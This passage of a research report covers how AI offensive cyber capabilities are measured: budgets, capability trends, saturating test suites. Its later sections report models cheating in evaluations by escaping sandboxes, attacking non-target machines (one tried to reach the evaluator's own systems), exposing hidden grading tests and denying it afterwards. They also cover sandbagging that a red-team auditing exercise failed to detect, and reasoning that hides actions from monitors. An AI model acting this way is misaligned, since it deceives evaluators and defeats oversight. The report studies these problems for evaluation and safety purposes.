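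A flat curve is also ambiguous. Two of the five models that McFadyen and colleagues analysed on The Last Ones levelled off before 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability early, while Mythos Preview levelled off because it was already completing most of the steps. A weak model's flat curve might also start rising again with a better scaffold. McFadyen and colleagues used only one simple scaffold and describe their results as a conservative lower bound.

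Evaluators often report the score at which a model levels off as spending increases. METR (2026) points out that this score isn't well defined if the model never levels off. Evaluators can instead fix a target score and report the lowest spending that achieves it. This is closer to what an attacker wants to know, but it has no finite value if the model never reaches the target.

### The cost of a success

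Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes a related measure, *expected cost per success*, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Irregular argues that it is suited to assessing attackers who can try many targets, retry without consequence and accept only occasional success.

The table shows an invented example in which an evaluator attempts one hard task 100 times at each of three budgets. The average cost rises a little less than in proportion to the budget, because successful attempts end early.

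| Illustrative budget per attempt | Average cost per attempt | Total cost | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million tokens | $0.50 | $50 | 1 | $50 |
| 10 million tokens | $2 | $200 | 10 | $20 |
| 50 million tokens | $9 | $900 | 20 | $45 |

With a limit of 2 million tokens, attempts are cheap, but nearly all of them end too soon. The agent succeeds most often with a limit of 50 million, but the evaluator also pays for long attempts that went wrong early and never recovered. The cost per success is therefore lowest at a limit between the two. AISI and Irregular saw the cost per success fall and then rise as the limit increased on their own difficult challenges.

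An attacker who can retry freely should choose the middle budget. For $900, they could make 450 attempts at 10 million tokens each and expect 45 successes, compared with 20 if they spent the same money on the longest attempts. But an attacker who gets only one attempt should pay for the longest, because it doubles the chance of success.

AISI suggests that evaluators could use the low point to choose a budget that gives a good estimate of capability without overspending. This seems risky when the aim is to find the most harmful thing a model can do. If a task takes at least 30 million tokens, attempts capped at 10 million will fail no matter how many the evaluator makes. An evaluator who averages over many tasks could find that 10 million is the most economical budget and so never see the model solve the hardest ones. Once longer runs have shown that an attack is possible, the measure is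 more useful for estimating what the attack would cost.

### Attackers who improve an agent after release

Attackers can use most of the same methods as evaluators to bring out a model's ability, and they have more time. Improvement is also easy on hacking tasks, because the attacker can usually tell whether an attempt worked. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an attacker could gain without expert help or a stronger model.

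They started with Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model, in an existing scaffold for CTFs. Their hypothetical attacker had the equivalent of eight hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip, at a cost of less than $36. The attacker could improve the agent in five ways:

- make more attempts at each task
- allow more rounds of commands within an attempt
- have the model rewrite its own prompt after each failure
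- train the model on its own successful attempts
- have the model redesign the scaffold's workflow, the sequence of steps it follows to plan and act.

Wei and colleagues tested the agents on 36 puzzles from a competition for high-school students. The original agent solved 58% on an average single attempt. The best strategy, prompt rewriting, improved on this by more than 40%, which implies a success rate above 81%. After each failure, the model read the record of the attempt and wrote new instructions for the next one. This found solutions faster than retrying with the same prompt.

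Part of this gain comes from the choice of baseline, since the 58% is for one attempt, while prompt rewriting had several. The comparison is fair if the attacker can start again, as when they have a copy of a program on their own machine, but less fair if a login page locks the account after a few failures. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend assessing the two situations separately. An attacker with only one chance at the real target can still improve the agent beforehand by practising on similar systems.

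Wei and colleagues also improved the model's performance on the test puzzles by training it on only 33 successful attempts at a separate set of practice puzzles. Training for ten passes through this data instead of five made the model's solutions less varied, so it gained less from repeated attempts.

The puzzles were easy and the model was fairly weak, so we can't expect the same 40% gain from a model of late 2026. But the experiment does show that attackers won't necessarily use the agent the developer tested. Retraining a model requires access to its weights or to a service that lets customers train it, but anyone who can use a model can rewrite its prompts. Wei and colleagues compared seven earlier evaluations and benchmarks, including the American and British institutes' test of o1, and none included prompt rewriting, self-training or workflow redesign.

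They recommended that evaluators, at a minimum, keep increasing the number of attempts and rounds until performance stops improving, and show that it has stopped. A year later, the performance of ten models was still improving at 50 million tokens.

### Ways to make thorough testing affordable

AISI's first proposal is a *minimum informative budget*, which it plans to find by checking whether the range of tasks a model can solve at all has stopped growing with more tokens. This would prevent obvious mistakes, such as allowing 2.5 million tokens for a task that no model has completed with fewer than 30 million. But if the range is still growing at the largest budget the evaluator can afford, no affordable budget qualifies. Evaluators also have to recheck the minimum for each new model, because newer models keep making progress at budgets where older ones have stalled.

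Evaluators could also use cheap runs to forecast the results of expensive ones. AISI is working on this but still lists it as an open question. Some evidence from other fields is encouraging. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) estimates a model's ability from easy questions, then uses that estimate to predict how success on harder questions will rise with the number of attempts. The predictions closely matched the actual results. However, they covered the effect of more attempts, and many of the gains in AISI's cyber tests came from longer attempts.

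Extending the curve from short runs could overestimate or underestimate what a model can do with a larger budget. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gave four agent systems, including Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.8, 100 million tokens on each of 14 problems outside cybersecurity. The agents' progress slowed, so a straight line through their early results could have been too optimistic. For an individual cyber task, the risk is underestimation. If a model needs 40 million tokens to solve a task, every run capped at 10 million will fail, and those failures will look the same as failures on a task it could never solve. A forecast might predict how many hard tasks a model will solve with a larger budget, but it is much less likely to predict which ones.

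*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a tool released by AISI that reduces the number of repeated runs without shortening any of them. As results come in, optstop calculates a credible interval, a range that has a set probability (97% by default) of containing the model's true success rate. It stops testing when the interval is as narrow as the evaluator requires or has stopped shrinking.

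Pilditch tested this method in nine settings with about 2,000 planned trials each. It would have cut the number of trials by between 57% and 97%, while changing the scores by only 0.006 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. The tests used public benchmarks in mathematics, science, general knowledge and writing. None involved an agent working through a long task.

The savings would probably be much smaller on a cyber range. Three completions in ten runs give a 95% interval about 50 percentage points wide, far wider than the 5 points Pilditch required, so there are no surplus runs to cut. AISI's *Optimal stopping* acknowledges that an evaluation with fewer planned trials will save fewer, but that cutting even a few can be worthwhile when each is expensive. The tool would be more useful on large sets of short tasks, and evaluators could use the savings for longer runs elsewhere.

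When successes are rare, stopping early could mean missing the only one. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the width of the interval by five before deciding whether to stop. To meet the 5-point target, the actual interval must then be narrower than 1 point, which by the 3/*p* rule would take roughly 300 runs without a success. optstop can stop sooner if the interval has stopped shrinking, although it applies a stricter check for this too. The nine main tests didn't exercise this safeguard, since their lowest success rate was about 5%, but Pilditch tested it separately.

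Stopping an individual run early is riskier. Researchers at Singapore Management University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University developed EarlyEval, which monitors a coding agent and stops it once the outcome seems clear. It cut the agents' steps by 13% to 26% and predicted the outcome correctly 89% to 97% of the time. That may be accurate enough for comparing coding agents during development. In a cyber evaluation, however, it would be most likely to misjudge runs that look hopeless for 10 million tokens and then succeed, which AISI and Irregular extended their budgets to find.

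Published elicitation protocols let outsiders judge how hard the evaluators tried, which they often can't do now. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources that reported results on five non-cyber benchmarks, and 42 of them gave no token budget. AISI wants evaluators to disclose their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time. If a developer reports that its model failed a 20-hour attack with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, readers will know to disregard the failure because the budget was too small.

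## How fast is capability growing, and how long does a test stay useful?

Evaluators mostly compare models released months or years apart by their time horizon, a measure METR's researchers introduced for software tasks. AISI assigns a human completion time to each task in its suite of narrow cyber tasks, then runs each model on the tasks under a 2.5-million-token cap and records how often the model succeeds.

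Models generally succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so the next step is to fit a falling curve to the results. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) describes the usual choice, a logistic (S-shaped) curve of success against the logarithm of human time. It can be written as:

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *H*₅₀)^*k*)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *H*₅₀ is the human time at which the model succeeds half the time, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the human time at which *p* is 0.8, which equals *H*₅₀ / 4^(1/*k*). If *k* is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour. If *k* is 0.5, the same model's 80% horizon is 15 minutes.

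AISI estimated an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The estimate applies only to tasks similar to those in AISI's suite, run under the same token cap.

Finally, evaluators fit an exponential curve to the best horizon among models at each date and report how long the curve takes to double. If the best horizon rose from 30 minutes to two hours in ten months, it doubled twice, so the doubling time is five months.

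Agents succeed less often on longer tasks, as if they ran some risk of failure for each minute the work would take a human. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* argues that curves of success against task length can't show whether this risk declines as a task goes on, though some analysts have concluded from them that it does. A mixture of tasks that are easy and hard for the model would produce the same shape even if the risk within each task never changed. Running the same task repeatedly can distinguish a declining risk from a mixture of tasks. The difference matters to an attacker, because retrying helps when a failure was bad luck but not when the task is beyond the model.

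### Estimates of the doubling time

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, estimated that the 50% horizon was doubling roughly every eight months. It had risen from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. AISI called eight months an upper bound, so the horizon may have been doubling faster. The calculation relied on experts' estimates of how long the tasks would take humans.

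By February 2026 AISI had cut its estimate to 4.7 months. The earlier estimate goes back to early 2023, while the new one starts in late 2024, when reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. Much of the difference could therefore reflect a single speed-up in late 2024 rather than a sharp acceleration over the winter between the two estimates. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then came in well above both trends, and in May AISI said it was unclear whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

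Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, applied the same method to 291 tasks with the help of ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the firm found that models' 50% horizon has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. With a budget of two million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of about three hours. With ten million, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5, a gain equal to about ten months of progress at the post-2024 rate.

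An earlier, rougher study found a similar growth rate but much shorter horizons. *extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) reported a doubling time of about five months and a best 50% horizon of six minutes in mid-2025, when AISI's figure was over an hour. Part of the gap may come from the human times used to measure task length, since Peters relied heavily on competition records of how quickly the fastest team solved a puzzle. In the discussion of Peters's *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025), a reader pointed out that a typical expert would take longer, and Peters agreed that using the fastest times could have lowered the horizons significantly.

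An error of this kind affects the doubling time less. If every human time is half what it should be, every model's horizon is halved too, but the horizons still double at the same rate. The error distorts the doubling time only if it differs between short and long tasks. The agreement between these studies on doubling time is therefore more informative than their disagreement on the horizons themselves, although they used overlapping models and the same method, and could share its flaws.

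| Estimate | Tasks | Period | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | From early 2023 | 50% and 80% | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | From late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus Research | Cyber | From 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus Research | Cyber | From 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months |
| Peters | Cyber | To mid-2025 | 50% | About 5 months |
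| AISI, from METR's results | Software | From late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months |

AISI had few models to work with, but leaving out any one of them moves the 4.7-month estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The long tasks are a bigger problem. Only six tasks in the suite take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. AISI has timed people on over a third of the suite, but it has only a few timings for these six tasks. It relies on expert estimates for tasks it hasn't timed.

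The strongest models have also stopped failing the six longest tasks. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within the cap of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. If a model never fails the longest tasks, AISI can't tell from the data where its success begins to fall, so its horizon could be far longer than the estimate. Without the cap, the models would fail too rarely for AISI to calculate horizons at all.

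The token cap also affects the measured pace of growth. AISI reported in July that, for models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the doubling time for those models is still 4.7 months at the lower budget, it is about 2.9 months at the higher one. This conversion is rough because the 4.7-month estimate comes from a longer period.

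### How long a set of tasks lasts

A simple calculation shows how long a suite can keep up with growth like this. If the best horizon is *H*, the longest task takes a person *T*, and horizons double every *D* months, then:

remaining life = *D* × log₂(*T* / *H*)

The suite has about 12 months of useful life left, assuming a doubling time of 4.7 months, a longest task of 12 hours and the two-hour horizon that AISI found at 2.5 million tokens. Using the 14-hour horizon at 50 million tokens instead gives minus one month, meaning the suite's useful life is already over, though the 14-hour estimate extends the curve past the longest task that AISI had described in May. The result therefore depends on the token budget, and attackers can choose the larger one.

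The formula assumes that horizons keep doubling at the same rate, that evaluators don't change the budget or add longer tasks, and that the time a task takes humans is a fair measure of its difficulty. It also assumes that a suite stays useful until the 80% horizon reaches its longest task.

This last assumption is generous. To see where a model starts to fail, evaluators need tasks well beyond its horizon. If the longest task must be at least four times the horizon, they lose two doublings, and the 12 months shrink to less than three. Even that may be optimistic, because Mythos Preview was already solving all the longest tasks under the lower cap. A model can do this and still have a modest estimated horizon if it fails some shorter tasks, because the curve is fitted to the whole suite. But those failures have little to do with length, so they are weak evidence of how the model would do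 on longer attacks.

Adding longer tasks keeps a test useful for only a little longer. Each doubling of the longest task's length adds 4.7 months, the doubling time for capability. To gain a year, evaluators would need a task about six times as long, which here means 70 hours of expert work. To gain two years, they would need one of about 400 hours, and someone would have to spend ten working weeks on it to establish how long it takes a human.

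A test suite that has become too easy for the leading models can still measure weaker ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open-weight models with earlier closed ones on 70 of AISI's narrow tasks, and found that GLM-5.2 lagged by four months and DeepSeek V4-Pro by five. If lags like these persist, a suite should stay useful for open-weight models about four or five months longer than for the leading models.

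### What saturation looks like

Models have saturated public tests as well. In December 2024, OpenAI's o1 solved 45% of Cybench tasks at least once in ten tries. About 16 months later, in April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete every task (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*).

A test can stop being useful before any model scores 100%, because some of its tasks may be faulty or impossible. Epoch AI found that about 5% of CyberGym's flaws have descriptions too vague to identify them, and suspects that the benchmark is essentially saturated. ExploitGym's creators privately estimated that 60% to 70% of its 898 flaws can be exploited with protections off. If the share is 65%, Mythos Preview's 157 successes are about 27% of the exploitable flaws, so ExploitGym can still measure improvement. In June 2026, Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws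 in source code, as opposed to exploiting them.

Saturated tests also make unequal models look equal. Epoch AI gives this as one reason people thought GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview. Scores on many of the benchmarks in the first comparisons were close to the maximum, and the gap in exploit writing became clear only with newer tests.

Even long attack scenarios have stayed difficult only briefly. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports that GPT-5.2-Codex, released in December 2025, completed none of CyScenarioBench. Mythos Preview succeeded in 29.2% of runs and its successor, Mythos 5, in 36.7%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 59%.

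When every run succeeds, evaluators can still compare time and cost. Help Net Security reports that the median run on Zero Energy took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and its successor 15.4 hours. These figures help estimate what an attack would cost, but they don't show which harder networks either model would fail on.

Designers of new puzzles could learn from human hacking competitions, where AI is causing the same problem. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) lists kinds of problem that the best agents still struggle with in live play, including new mathematical cryptography, logic written specially for one puzzle, and race conditions (flaws that depend on the exact timing of events). A test made only of these would stay difficult for longer, but it would cover a narrow part of what attackers do.

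### Building harder tests in time

AISI has been making its tests harder since it began evaluating models in November 2023, but the intervals between stages have become very short. In its December 2025 report, models were still struggling with the second and third of nine flags in an early cyber range. In March 2026, AISI published results for seven models on two new ranges, and Mythos Preview had completed both by May. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* reports that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, AISI had a third range, Doing Life, that no current model could solve.

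Defended ranges have taken longer. In April AISI said it planned to test models against active monitoring, endpoint detection (software that looks for malicious activity on each machine) and real-time incident response. In July its ranges still had no active defenders or defensive tools. AISI has tested models on Zero Energy, a range it built with the security company SpecterOps, which added hardened systems and automated endpoint protection. Zero Energy had no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion, so it didn't fully meet the April plan.

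Adding defenders will probably make tests even slower to build. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) say that tests with defenders are significantly more complex and expensive to build, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. They still think the realism is necessary, because models have outgrown the simpler settings.

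Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. With horizons doubling every 4.7 months, a test that takes that long to build is only about half as hard for the best models when it opens as it was when work began. To stay useful for a year after it opens, the test has to allow for 17 months of growth, so its tasks should be about 12 times as long as the current horizon. For a 14-hour horizon, that means tasks that take an expert about 170 hours.

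Evaluators could build ranges faster by automating construction. *RangeFactory* (2026) is an attempt to build, at scale, ranges in which an attacker has to move through several machines. It draws on earlier projects that generate range designs with language models and on others that turn public vulnerability records into working tasks. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) cites a method for generating network layouts automatically and an AI assistant that reduced scenario development time.

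Generating tasks automatically could save evaluators a lot of routine work, and fresh variants would make it harder for models to rely on memorised solutions. But new networks of the same difficulty would saturate together, however many there were. When a generator starts from a known vulnerability, a solution exists, but the hardest tests now need problems nobody has solved. If no model can solve a generated task, evaluators need another way to tell whether it's hard or just broken. They also still need to time people on the tasks if they want to measure horizons.

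Another approach is to let the difficulty rise with the models. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* compares an attacking agent working alone with the same kind of agent facing an AI defender, which monitors the network, strengthens it and responds to intrusions. The test gets harder as defending models improve. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* also recommends pitting AI systems against each other. But the score then depends on both sides. If a new attacker wins as often against a new defender as the old attacker did against the old one, both may have improved a lot, and the threat to a company with last year's defences may be much greater. Evaluators would have to keep some old defenders as a fixed reference, and tests against those would eventually saturate too.

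### Did growth accelerate in 2026?

How hard the next test needs to be depends on whether the models of spring 2026 continued the trend or broke from it. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, told a US House subcommittee in June that they continued it. The forum is an industry-supported non-profit whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI. Meserole cited an early 2025 forecast that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, would reach 87% by early 2026. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Mythos later scored 93%, which he called only slightly above the projection.

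This is weak evidence against a jump. SWE-bench Verified isn't a cyber test, and because the forecast was 87%, no model could have beaten it by more than 13 points. The move from 80% to 93% also cut the share of unsolved problems from 20% to 7%, which is a large drop.

Meserole also traced the discovery of real vulnerabilities. An AI agent found one in the database program SQLite in summer 2024, researchers at Berkeley found 15 zero-days in spring 2025, and Google's Big Sleep agent had found about 20 by that August. These examples support his point that policymakers had warning. But eight months later Anthropic claimed thousands for Mythos Preview, which is faster growth than going from one to about 20 in a year. The counts aren't a reliable measure of ability, because they also depend on how much each project spent on searching.

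Epoch AI made a more direct comparison by combining about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval of 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Both intervals exclude zero, which is good evidence that the two models were ahead of trend on what the index measures, mostly the ability to write exploits.

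It is much less clear that the ability to find flaws made a similar jump. Epoch AI found that reports of serious vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May, after Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits, so the organisations may simply have searched harder. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had reportedly already scanned.

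In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger thezvi takes a position between the two. He thinks Mythos was in line with the trend after allowing for its larger size and the time that had passed, but that the renewed ability to make models larger was effectively a break from it. For someone planning a test, the cause matters less than whether the faster pace continues. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* assumes it will, and urges policymakers to treat the "accelerating trajectory" as a national security risk.

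AISI has also moved towards this view. In May it was unsure whether the pace had changed, but in December, after the Zero Energy result, it described progress since April as an acceleration and said it saw no evidence of a slowdown, The Jakarta Post reported. The result is strong evidence of further progress, but it can't be used to estimate a rate, because GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the range and both Astra models always did.

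A one-off jump would keep later models a constant amount ahead of the old trend, while a faster trend would put each new model further ahead than the last. To tell these apart, evaluators need a test hard enough for both the spring models and their successors, and most of AISI's narrow suite is now too easy. Until they have one, they must assume a doubling time when planning new tests. A test that takes five months to build and should last another year needs tasks about 12 times as long as the current horizon if the doubling time is 4.7 months, and about 55 times as long if it is 2.9 months.

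## Can a score be trusted when models cheat or recognise the test?

A harder task gives a better measurement only if the model does the task. It may instead *cheat* by taking a shortcut to the goal that is out of scope or forbidden. It may also already know the answer from its training data or be able to find it online, which evaluators call *contamination*. Cheating and contamination make a score too high, while *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance, makes it too low. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is in a test, mainly distorts evidence about conduct, because a model may behave differently when it expects to be graded.

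A claim that a model is safe because it failed the tests is more vulnerable to sandbagging than to cheating, but evaluators can also make a score too low by how they handle the cheating they catch.

### How often models try to cheat

AISI measured cheating in its own cyber evaluations and published the results in July 2026 in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. AISI counts an action as cheating if it is out of scope or breaks a stated rule, and the model uses it to reach the goal by a shortcut the task shouldn't permit. Intent doesn't matter, so a model that has misread the rules can still cheat. An unexpected solution isn't necessarily cheating. For example, the models that went through Zero Energy's misconfigured router took a route that a correct setup would have closed, but they stayed inside the simulated network.

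Nobody prompted the models to cheat. A separate language model, the monitor, read the record of each run and flagged attempts to cheat. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then checked it against examples of cheating that people had found by hand. Because the monitor may still miss some attempts, AISI treats the cheating rates as lower bounds.

Each of the five models was run 475 times, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates for all five models but a count only for GPT-5.4. Each of the other counts below is the only whole number out of 475 that matches the model's rate.

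| Model | Runs with a detected attempt, out of 475 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60 | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 7.8% |

AISI probably used its suite of 95 narrow tasks, since five attempts at each would make 475 runs. If the runs were independent, the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview would be too large to be due to chance, but chance could explain the differences among the three OpenAI models. The runs probably weren't fully independent, since a model that cheats on a task once is likely to cheat on it again.

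AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating, and thinks the way a developer trains a model has a large influence on how often it cheats. Five models from two companies are too few to settle this. But Mythos Preview is much better at hacking than Opus 4.7 and cheated at a slightly lower rate, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily cheat more.

The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that weren't the target (including the one they were running on), probed the evaluation software for the answer, and sometimes guessed. According to The Decoder, the OpenAI models mostly attacked other systems and searched online, while the Claude models tended to get around their sandbox restrictions. When a configuration error made a task impossible, one model used an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems.

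These rates count attempts to cheat, so they don't mean that GPT-5.4's published scores are 14% too high. Many attempts may have failed, and reviewers can discount any that worked. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability evaluations, and to the best of its knowledge no model has cheated undetected in the results it reports. A model could still have used a shortcut that neither the monitor nor the reviewers recognised, and the number of attempts they caught doesn't reliably indicate how many they missed.

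### Asking the model, or reading its reasoning

Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated is the easiest way to check, but it is unreliable. When AISI tried this, the models didn't consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some admitted the action but said the rules allowed it, which AISI thinks could be a genuine misunderstanding. Reviewers can use an admission to decide what to investigate, but a denial is very weak evidence that the model didn't cheat.

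Evaluators can also read the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes as it works. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the relevant step in 87% of its cheating cases, because the model controls how much it writes. In 40% of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases, the reasoning gave no sign of the unauthorised action. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this part of the study because it didn't have full access to their reasoning. In some other cases, the reasoning discussed whether an action would be cheating, and the model then took the action anyway.

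Reading a model's reasoning is also becoming less useful. AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several properties that let monitors catch a model misbehaving were weakening. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning revealed less about its misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol's had, mostly because it was shorter. Outside evaluators often see only a summary of the reasoning, and on AISI's long simulated cyber runs with GPT-6 Astra, up to 80% of the summaries were missing.

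### One model with three time horizons

When evaluators catch a model cheating, they still have to decide how to score the attempt. METR (2026) faced this decision in June when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software task suite. The model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

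METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon under three scoring rules.

| How METR scored cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, or about 4.6 doublings. AISI estimated from METR's earlier results that software horizons double every 4.2 months. At that rate, the gap equals about 19 months of progress, and it is entirely due to the scoring rule.

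Scoring cheating attempts as failures assumes the model would have failed if it had followed the instructions, and scoring them as successes assumes it would have succeeded. Leaving them out assumes the remaining tasks are a fair sample, but doing so left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for estimating the time horizon.

METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art on software and research tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the standard rule put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. If GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on tasks it could have solved honestly, the standard rule understated its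 ability.

Recording cheating only as a failure would discard especially important evidence in a cyber evaluation, because the shortcut may itself be an attack. A model that breaks into the scoring software hasn't completed the assigned task, but it has shown some of the ability the test was meant to measure. Publishing the result under more than one scoring rule, as METR did, at least lets readers see how much it depends on the rule.

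### Answers the model already knows

Contamination can be harder to spot than cheating, because a model that has memorised an answer doesn't have to break a rule. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. OpenAI thinks memorised vulnerabilities may have inflated the result. In one task, the model couldn't exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that to take control of the program.

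Reviewers could tell that the model was recalling an exploit in that case because it switched from the assigned flaw to a different one. If it had remembered an exploit for the assigned flaw, the record might have looked as though the model had worked it out itself. A score based on recall is still informative, because a remembered exploit is dangerous to anyone who hasn't installed the patch, but it can't show how well the model would handle an unpublished flaw.

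Rerunning a task without the leaked answer shows how much the leak mattered. After publishing results for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, Anthropic found 11 cases in which a multi-agent version of the model had reached the answer in an unintended way. It blocked the leaks and reran those problems, and the model still solved 8. The corrected score was 86.57%, down from 86.81%. If Anthropic had marked all 11 as failures, it would have penalised the model for 8 problems it could solve without the leak.

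Rerunning a web research question takes little time. Runs on Zero Energy last many hours, so replacing even a few suspect ones could take days unless the evaluator has several copies of the range.

### Detecting deliberate underperformance

A reviewer can find the action a model took to cheat, but a model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, only has to fail, and models fail for many other reasons. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how AISI set two teams against each other to test whether evaluators could tell sandbagging from ordinary failure.

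A red team of three or four people prepared five models. It trained some to underperform on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the researchers check that the hidden ability was there. The rest were decoys, which performed normally but had habits that might look suspicious, such as switching languages. A blue team of similar size then had to identify the sandbagging models and the tests on which they underperformed.

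In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could read transcripts, try different prompts, and use simple classifiers called *probes* to look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly accusing all three honest models. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. It found the sandbagger it had missed, but its total rose only to two out of five, below the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

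Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. After Taylor and colleagues trained the sandbagging models on a single correct answer from the test, they all performed at their full level. But some of the honest models also improved, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. An evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do may not need that proof, but a developer deciding whether to trust the model does, because AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* notes that sandbagging could be a sign of other deception.

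This method needs a correct answer to train on, which the hardest cyber tests may not have. For example, nobody can demonstrate a solution to one of Irregular's Elite challenges if the target can't be broken into. Evaluators also need permission to train the model, and outside organisations often don't get it. Training on a different test didn't work reliably, because some models underperformed only on selected tasks.

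The exercise was small, with only one blue team and sandbagging models that all came from one open-weight model, Llama 3.3 70B. It was also somewhat artificial, because a red team had deliberately trained the models to hide what they were doing. A model that learned to sandbag by itself might have to reason about when to underperform, which could make it easier to catch, or it might resist the training that restores its ability. The result is good evidence that current detection methods can fail against a determined adversary, but it can't be used to estimate how often real models sandbag.

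*White Box Control at UK AISI* reports that AISI searched its past test runs for overt signs of sandbagging and found none, though it did find some evaluation awareness and some soft refusals. This is mildly reassuring about open sandbagging, but the auditing game suggests that a similar search could easily miss a model that imitated a weaker one well.

In its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model could sandbag, or deliberately underperform, without detection when testers told it to. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch the model sandbagging covertly. Because the model was following instructions, this isn't evidence that it sandbags unasked. It also doesn't weaken OpenAI's judgement that GPT-6 Astra has reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, because a model can't produce a working exploit by underperforming. Sandbagging would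 matter more for OpenAI's judgement that the model falls short of the High level in AI self-improvement.

### Models that recognise the test

A capture-the-flag task is obviously a test, and recognising that needn't affect how well a model hacks. Recognition matters more when evaluators want to see whether a model will take a forbidden shortcut. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better because it expects to be graded, or worse because it thinks nobody will get hurt.

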